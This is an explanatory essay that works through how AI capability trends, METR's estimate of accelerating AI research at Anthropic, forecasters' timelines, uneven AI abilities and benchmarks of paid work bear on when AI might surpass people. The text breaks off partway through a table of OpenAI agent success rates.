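The chart is good evidence that AI systems can now complete much longer software and research tasks than before when the goal is clear and a computer can check the result. Most of the criticisms don't undermine the estimated doubling time, but any single model's horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Marcus points out that even a 16-hour horizon doesn't show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a system that can complete a week-long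 programming task could still fail at another kind of task that takes a person a few minutes.

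## How a crossing date is worked out from a trend

If a quantity keeps doubling at regular intervals, a short formula gives the time it needs to reach a target:

Waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target / present level)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to come. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week. If a reader treats a working year of 2,000 hours as the human level, the target is 50 times the present level, or about 5.6 doublings away. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, those doublings would take about 20 months from Astra's release, which puts the crossing in spring 2028. At the seven months in METR's original paper, they would take about 40 months, which puts it at the start of 2030.

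Raising the target tenfold, to 20,000 hours, adds 3.3 doublings, which take 12 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. If Astra's true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, the wait grows by one doubling time. That delay is the same however distant the target is, but an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait proportionally, so it shifts the date by more months when the target is further away.

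Forecasters revise both the doubling time and the required horizon. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

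Suppose the 80% horizon at that time was one hour, and a year means 2,000 working hours. The formula gives a wait of 69 months with the old numbers, 60 with only the target changed, 50 with only the doubling time changed, and 44 with both changed. Kokotajlo uses a more complicated model, in which his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August 2026 the group trusted this method less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extend a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers.

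### Scores with a ceiling

A test score can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100 percent. Suppose an AI system scores 50 percent on a test and its odds of answering correctly double every six months. It will reach 90 percent, where the odds are nine to one, in about 19 months, and 99 percent in about 40. Someone who extends the score in a straight line from 50 percent, where it is rising fastest, will expect 90 percent in about 14 months and 99 percent in about 17.

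The crossing date therefore depends heavily on how steep the curve is near the human line. The system takes about a month to gain three points at 50 percent but more than three months at 90 percent, so a small error in a high human baseline can move the date by three months.

### Three curves through the same points

The waiting-time formula assumes the doubling time stays constant, but growth might speed up, or follow an S-shape and level off. The table compares three invented curves that start at 40 hours and at first grow at nearly the same speed. On the steady curve, the horizon doubles every four months. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

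| Months from now | S-shaped | Steady doubling | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 | 77 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 143 | 160 | 174 |
| 12 | 250 | 320 | 418 |
| 16 | 400 | 640 | 1,150 |
| 24 | 730 | 2,560 | 16,600 |

After eight months, the highest curve is about 20 percent above the lowest. That gap is much smaller than the usual error in a single model's horizon, so nobody could tell from the measurements which curve AI was following. Yet the accelerating curve passes 2,000 hours at month 18 and the steady one at month 23, while the S-shaped one never does. The accelerating curve becomes infinite at month 40, so it can't describe real progress for long.

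Epoch AI compared how well different curve shapes fitted four measures of AI progress, using data from 2023 onwards. It found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them, including its own capabilities index and METR's time horizon. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. Two straight lines would mean that progress has moved to a faster but steady pace, while a curve that keeps bending upward would mean that it is still speeding up.

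Even with straight lines, the projected crossing date depends a lot on where the analyst puts the break between them. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the slopes for different breaks. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, progress rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. With the break at the earlier Opus 4.5, it rises from 15.5 to 28.8, a factor of 1.9. A gain of 20 points would take less than four months at 67.4 points a year and more than eight months at 28.8.

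The data points alone seldom show which curve a trend will follow, so forecasters also look at what drives the growth. Developers could run short of money, chips or data. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) called the investment behind the current pace "potentially unsustainable". A company that triples its spending every year spends 81 times as much after four years, and few could do that for long. New ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement in algorithms tends to take more work than the last.

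AI's help with AI research could make the curve steeper. Urban's 2015 argument about a self-improving machine relied on this possibility, which nobody could measure at the time. By autumn 2026, outside evaluators could at least try to measure it.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

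According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. The main evidence they could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

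Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The difference matters for graphs drawn only from public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

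The figure of 1.9 also depends on how the analyst handles the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

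METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, but thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told the evaluators that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own.

Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

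Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. But METR published findings that were awkward for the company. It judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

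METR lists several reasons why it might be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later speedup look larger than it was. For example, if an index rose by 10 points a year and then by 20, its pace doubled, but if 13 points a year would have been normal, the recent pace is only about 1.5 times normal. METR might also be underestimating progress, since some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in that finding.

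The published evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely. It doesn't establish a doubling, and the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up rests largely on METR's judgement.

### What a faster pace does to the date

Suppose a forecast based on Anthropic's rate before October 2025 had AI reaching some target in 24 months. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the wait is 12 months. At 1.3 times the old rate it is about 18 months, and at 3 times it is 8. Halving the 20-month wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would probably count some of the acceleration twice, because the 3.6-month doubling time behind it comes from recent models.

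The later pace matters as much. If the pace falls back to the old rate after six months, the 24-month wait shrinks only to 18 months. If it doubles again every six months, the wait shrinks to between seven and eight months.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it is natural to expect a compounding speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) first estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms, and researchers directly speed up only the algorithms. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra estimates a speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 times because METR's figures are uncertain.

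Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If the amount of computation for experiments is fixed, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, so finding algorithmic improvements 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

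Cotra points out that this matches an informal estimate by Anthropic's employees, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The support is weak because the figure comes from quick polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR considered those polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

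If better models keep speeding up the researchers who build the next ones, a simple extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year. Her model also suggests that progress could be slower, because each further doubling of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour when experiments are scarce.

### Forecasts with different targets

METR's report led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

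They estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This fits METR's numbers, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

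Their methods give these dates for a SAR:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of "research taste", skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
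| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's internal data, and one error could shift many of the dates together. The blogger who found METR's results unsurprising still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent (thezvi, *Quickly, There’s No Time*), and he worries that people are treating superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome.

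Larger groups of forecasters gave much later dates, though all of them answered before METR's report. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The dates in the next table assume this happens.

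Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has questions about two kinds of AGI. The "weakly general" system must pass tests that include a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" must pass harder tests and assemble a complicated model car.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for AI Impacts and asked the same question in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the researchers' estimates of when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could fully take over every occupation.

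| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than strong professionals in non-physical jobs | 2047 |
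| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

The choice of target explains some of these gaps. On Metaculus, requiring harder tests and the assembly of a model car makes the forecast date about four years later. In AI Impacts' survey, replacing "task" with "occupation" makes it 69 years later, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Since changing one word moves the survey's answer so much, that answer can't have come from a careful reading of a trend.

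Different targets can't explain why the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are about twenty years apart. Both forecasts cover most non-physical work, and the AI Futures Project sets the higher bar, since it compares AI with top experts. The waiting-time formula also shows that the target can't account for the gap. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, moving a crossing from 2028 to 2050 would take 73 more doublings, or a target about 10²² times as high. Someone who expects 2050 must think that growth will slow a great deal, or that the quantity on the graph isn't what makes AI better than professionals.

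### The record of dated predictions

Predictions that AI would soon match or exceed general human ability have often been too early. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2020 Elon Musk told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024 he said AI would be smarter than any one human in about 20 months. In January 2026, after that date had passed, he said it would take another 11 to 23 months. Musk did not name a measure or a rate of growth, so nobody can tell whether he set the target too low or overestimated the speed of progress.

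Forecasts of test scores, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. He reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the forecasters expected 12.7 percent and the result was 50.3 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

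Both of these errors can occur together, because AI can improve on tests faster than forecasters expect and still take longer than expected to match people in general. A few well-known cases can't show how often each error occurs, but they are a reason to distrust both forecasts that a benchmark score will barely rise and claims about AI's general ability that are based on a score's steep rise.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to check because it includes many numbers. It describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed on quantitative measures at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, which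 by the same calculation gives roughly mid-2027 to late 2028.

The same group now says that AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Progress can be behind schedule in total and still be faster than planned at the moment, so both claims can be true. But the lead depends on METR's central estimate and could disappear if the true acceleration is nearer 1.3. It also concerns Anthropic's results on well-specified tasks, whereas Naam found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had predicted.

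## Whether the weak spots will close

AI won't surpass people in every domain until it surpasses them in its weakest one, and a trend in its best or average results can't show when that will happen. Many people call the uneven edge of AI's abilities the "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 experiment with GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

### The consultants' experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did work much like their usual assignments. Each consultant first completed a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One continued without AI, one could use GPT-4, and one could use GPT-4 and received training materials on how to write prompts.

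About half the consultants developed a shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, from listing ideas to writing a press release. The other half advised the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in notes from interviews with staff.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
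|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: clarity and persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on the shoe task, but made them about 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand. Graders who didn't know the correct answer still found the recommendations written with AI more persuasive, including the wrong ones. The trained group chose the right brand least often, though the difference between it and the other GPT-4 group could be due to chance.

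The researchers had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, and they tried several versions beforehand. One such task is enough to show that AI could help with one job and harm another that people find about equally hard, but not how much of a consultant's work resembled the brand task. The experiment also measured people using AI rather than AI alone, so some of the lost accuracy came from consultants trusting an answer they could have checked. The results are for an older model, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

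### Pueyo's circle and Fraser's star

In late 2025, the writer Tomas Pueyo posted drawings on X in which AI's weak spots disappear. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, a blue circle represents everything people can do, and AI starts as a small, irregular pink shape inside it. The shape grows in every direction, but faster in some than in others, so for a while it has spikes outside the circle and gaps within it. In the last drawing, it covers the whole circle and extends far beyond it.

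Colin Fraser, a data scientist, replied with a drawing that shows AI's abilities as a pink star. As AI improves, the star's points get longer but the gaps between them stay deep, so the star never covers the whole circle of human abilities. He then redrew the human circle as a star too, because people are also good at some things and bad at others, and the two stars overlap only in places.

Neither Pueyo's drawing nor Fraser's contains any data, and they differ in what they assume about AI's weakest areas. Pueyo assumes that these areas keep improving while human ability stays roughly fixed, so even slow progress will eventually bring them to the human level. Fraser assumes that progress in them stops, or becomes too small to matter, before AI reaches that level.

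In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses an economic model to suggest why surprising failures persist while average scores rise. The model compares an AI system to a bridge whose pylons are tasks the system can answer correctly. Between pylons, the system has to guess from the nearest ones, so longer spans are less safe. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate. The average span is 5 metres, but the 8-metre spans make up 80 percent of the bridge's length. Doubling the number of pylons makes the bridge safer by shrinking the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but it stays just as uneven, with the long spans still making up 80 percent of its length.

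His numbers also imply that AI can stay jagged and still cover the circle. If spans are safe up to 6 metres, the first bridge has dangerous stretches and the second has none, but only because the new pylons divide every span. If developers had put them all in the short spans, the 8-metre spans would be as dangerous as before, as in Fraser's drawing. The outcome therefore depends on whether the work that improves AI also reaches its weak areas. If it does, AI will be far ahead of people in most areas by the time it catches up in the last one. For this reason, The Algorithmic Bridge objects to Pueyo labelling his final drawing "AGI".

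Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' study, thinks AI may never quite match the full range of human abilities. His main reason, in *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, is that language models don't learn permanently from new tasks. AI companies are working on this, but it may be harder than they expect. Without such memory, AI would struggle with many human tasks while being superhuman at others.

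Mollick also says that gaps close because developers concentrate on whatever is holding a system back, which the historian Thomas Hughes called a "reverse salient". For example, AI could already summarise a book for a presentation, but it had to make the slides by writing code, and they looked dull. Then Google released an image model good enough to draw each slide as a picture, which removed most of that limit at once. Mollick expects many more sudden advances like this, though so far each has left other gaps for people to fill.

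In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner lists features of work that could keep AI behind in some areas. A programmer can paste a whole program into a model, but a colleague of hers who manages finances at Georgetown University has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to ask for an exception, which is much harder to write down. In military work, adversaries will try to trick the system, while a team of scientists can usually assume that everyone is cooperating. Other work is physical. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment and figures out why they don't quite work. She doubts that an AI without such experience could advise him as well as a veteran could over a video call.

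Toner thinks lasting jaggedness is consistent with AI eventually becoming better than people at most or all things. She objects to extending a trend to its end while ignoring the order in which abilities arrive. This is a good argument against reading a single date off a graph, but it doesn't support Fraser's drawing.

### Why AI's abilities are uneven

The most common explanation is that developers can train models best on tasks with answers they can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well for mathematics and code but badly for business strategy, where results take years to appear. It also works badly for Toner's example of planning a child's summer camps, which isn't intellectually demanding but has no obvious score. Dell'Acqua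 and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that models' abilities "spike" near the areas where checking is possible. Morris and colleagues also suggest that this kind of training may increase jaggedness.

The data that models learn from are uneven too. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that text and images record what people did but much less of the thinking behind it. A published proof, for example, seldom includes the approaches its author tried and abandoned. Abilities that leave few traces in the data, such as monitoring one's own work or switching strategy, therefore tend to stay weak.

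Mineault and colleagues add that developers rarely test for these abilities. They collected the 37 benchmarks that three companies reported when they launched GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had an AI model sort them by the abilities they test. Only two clearly covered the least developed group: ARC-AGI-2, which tests working out unfamiliar rules, and a customer service test. Developers who don't measure a weakness are less likely to notice it and have less reason to fix it.

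A third cause is the lack of lasting learning that worries Mollick. A new employee gets better at a job over several months, whereas a model mostly stays as it is until its developer retrains it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out that AI companies make up for this by training models in separate skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But even if they soon will, the effort isn't pointless, because companies can earn money in the meantime from a model that can use Excel. Still, a company can close many gaps one at a time without giving its models the ability to close new ones themselves.

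Part of the unevenness in AI's abilities comes from measuring them against people's, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue. All the gaps still matter to whether AI will surpass people, because that question is about human abilities.

### Testing the explanations

Nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps a large model needs for a task, so it is hard to tell which ones it failed to learn. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoided this problem by training very small networks on an invented game. Each board has five slots containing numbers. A high total in the first slot turns a hidden switch on, and a low total turns it off. The switch sets the odds for what kind of board comes next, which the network has to predict. The other four slots don't affect the odds.

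After training, Tsiokos used a simple statistical method to try to read each slot's total from the network's internal state. This worked 97 to 98 percent of the time for the first slot, but only 5 to 10 percent for the others. Adding up one slot is no harder than adding up another, so the difference comes from what the training task required.

The networks also made some large errors in the game itself. Their average error was tiny, but on some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, the predicted odds were about as wrong as if the switch had been in the opposite position. Some errors remained even when he supplied the correct totals, so missing knowledge explains only part of the failures. The experiment is clear evidence that training for one goal can leave closely related abilities undeveloped. Tsiokos acknowledges that it is an open question whether the same thing happens in systems many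 millions of times larger.

Mineault and colleagues tested full-sized models. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten times each to write a web page for practising chess, with three positions in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models could write the code for a board with movable pieces, but none completed the whole task reliably. They failed most often because they included impossible positions. In separate sessions, the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeated feedback on its mistakes. It kept making up positions, even though it had already loaded chess software that could have checked them.

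This looks like a failure of self-monitoring, but one task can't establish the cause, and the researchers expected that newer models might soon succeed at it. So they looked for broader evidence in METR's time horizons. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the 80% horizon remained about a fifth as long. This means that a model's success rate drops from 80 to 50 percent when tasks become five times as long. Mineault and colleagues estimate that people's success rate drops that much only when tasks become 25 times as long. They suggest that people's success rate declines more slowly because people notice their mistakes and recover.

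The human figure is doubtful. It comes from contractors with a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes, so it implies that skilled professionals reach 80% success only on tasks shorter than four minutes. The steady ratio among AI models has better support, although METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve. But a steady ratio also means that the 80% horizon grew about 240-fold, so the models, like Gans's bridge, became much more reliable without changing shape.

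### Which weaknesses have gone

Mollick recalls that very hard mathematics was a well-known weakness of AI until recently, but in July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Several other weaknesses have disappeared or shrunk since critics pointed them out.

| Weakness | Earlier AI result | Later AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exactly 269 words | 401 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 269 words in one attempt, o3 | Not tested |
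| ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles | 41%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75%, Gemini 3 Pro | 64% on average |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, September 2026 | 100%, set by those who finished |
| Ordinary computer tasks (OSWorld) | About 12% | 66.3%, early 2026 | Less than 6 points higher |

Other weaknesses remained when researchers last measured them. AI was about 40 points behind people at reading analogue clocks and learned about half as much as human experts from educational videos, though those results predate GPT-6 Astra. The most recent evidence is from November 2026, when METR found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, though newer models did better than older ones.

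The weaknesses that have disappeared all involve tasks that a computer can score, which fits the explanation based on checkable answers. But clock reading remains a weakness, even though it is just as easy to score and a developer could generate millions of pictures of clocks with known times. Checkable answers are therefore not enough to close a gap. A developer also has to train the model for the task, and the model has to process images well enough to learn it.

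Overall, the evidence fits Pueyo's assumption better than Fraser's, with one important exception. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. Within two and a half years, GPT-5 scored above zero on three of them. The fourth, storing new memories, stayed at zero, as Fraser drew it.

### The charge that critics keep choosing new weaknesses

People who expect AI to surpass humans soon can reply that critics change their examples whenever AI catches up. This reply fairly applies to The Algorithmic Bridge, which called ARC-AGI-3 its new favourite benchmark and compared giving the benchmark's games to ChatGPT with asking a fish to climb a tree. In September 2026, Astra passed the human baseline on those games with the more helpful harness. A critic could now switch to clocks, and later to something else, because AI systems have so many uses that anyone who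 looks for a failure will find one.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the critic is trying to prove. One real weakness refutes a claim of dominance, no matter when the critic thought of it. But if the critic argues that AI will never catch up, a changing list of examples is evidence against that view, because each replacement means an earlier gap has closed. A fairer test of progress would be to fix the list in advance and record how long each weakness lasts.

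Some critics answer that the examples were only symptoms of a deeper problem. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from 2025, concedes that it is getting harder to say exactly what AI lacks, but insists that something is missing because AI still can't do many things. This is candid, but the claim is so vague that almost any remaining failure would seem to confirm it.

The charge doesn't apply to critics who name a general deficit and stick to it. Mollick and Patel both pointed to the lack of lasting learning in late 2025, and Mineault and colleagues still listed it in August 2026, after the models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming. Their claim can also be tested, since a model that became steadily better at an unfamiliar job over several months, without its developer retraining it, would refute it.

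## Whether a crossing on a test carries over to real work

To look for weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss, researchers give AI models work that people are paid to do. They have tested models on single assignments from dozens of professions, whole freelance projects and the daily work of AI companies. The same model can look close to an expert on one of these tests and almost useless on another.

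### Single assignments and whole projects

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the work of 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose those that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and a finished product that serves as the human baseline.

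Other experts in the same occupation compare the human product with a model's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The blinding isn't perfect, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

OpenAI published results for 220 of the tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Among OpenAI's models, the win rate rose from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 35.2 percent for o3 and 39.0 percent for GPT-5.

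On a chart of these scores, the human baseline is a line at 50 percent. If ties count as successes, a model can reach that line and still be worse than the experts. Suppose two equally good professionals tie in 20 percent of comparisons and each wins 40 percent. Each then wins or ties 60 percent of the time. A model that reaches only 50 percent with the same share of ties wins 30 percent of comparisons and loses 50 percent.

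Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that the best models are approaching industry experts in the quality of what they deliver. Each task involved making one finished product from complete instructions. The conclusion doesn't extend to whole occupations, because the tasks leave out conversations with other people, specialised company software and unwritten knowledge. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

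The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects. Its 240 projects, collected mostly from people who work through the website Upwork, include animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

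The best system, an agent called Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Assignments from 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Judges | Experts who don't know which product is human | Evaluators who do know |
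| Best score | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, Manus |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

Both sets of scores date from October 2025, so they can't show how well a model such as GPT-6 Astra would do. Because both include GPT-5, they still help explain how two tests of paid work can produce such different results.

A stricter pass mark probably isn't the reason. Under the RLI's rule, an AI's work can pass even if it is less polished than the freelancer's, as long as it satisfies the brief equally well and a client would accept it. Evaluators who know which product a human made could be biased against the AI's, but many of the failures left little room for bias. Nearly 18 percent of the AI products had corrupted files, and 36 percent were incomplete. In one kind of failure, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

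The mix of work explains more of the gap between GDPval and the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. The RLI has much more design, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to look at or listen to its own product to notice mistakes. The few RLI projects that AI completed were mostly in its stronger areas, including sound editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

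On GDPval, models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as the tasks got longer. A longer project usually has more parts, and a client may reject the whole project because of one bad part.

GDPval is therefore more useful to a manager who writes complete briefs and checks the results, and the RLI to a client who wants to replace a freelancer entirely. Even a perfect score on the RLI wouldn't show that AI had surpassed people at remote work in general, because Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other jobs that require dealing with clients or colleagues.

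### What agents finish inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded at real work its researchers gave them between January and July. An AI classifier read the records, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose, but someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

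In its November update, OpenAI counts tasks that agents completed without help. It reports that between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with figures for broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

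| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
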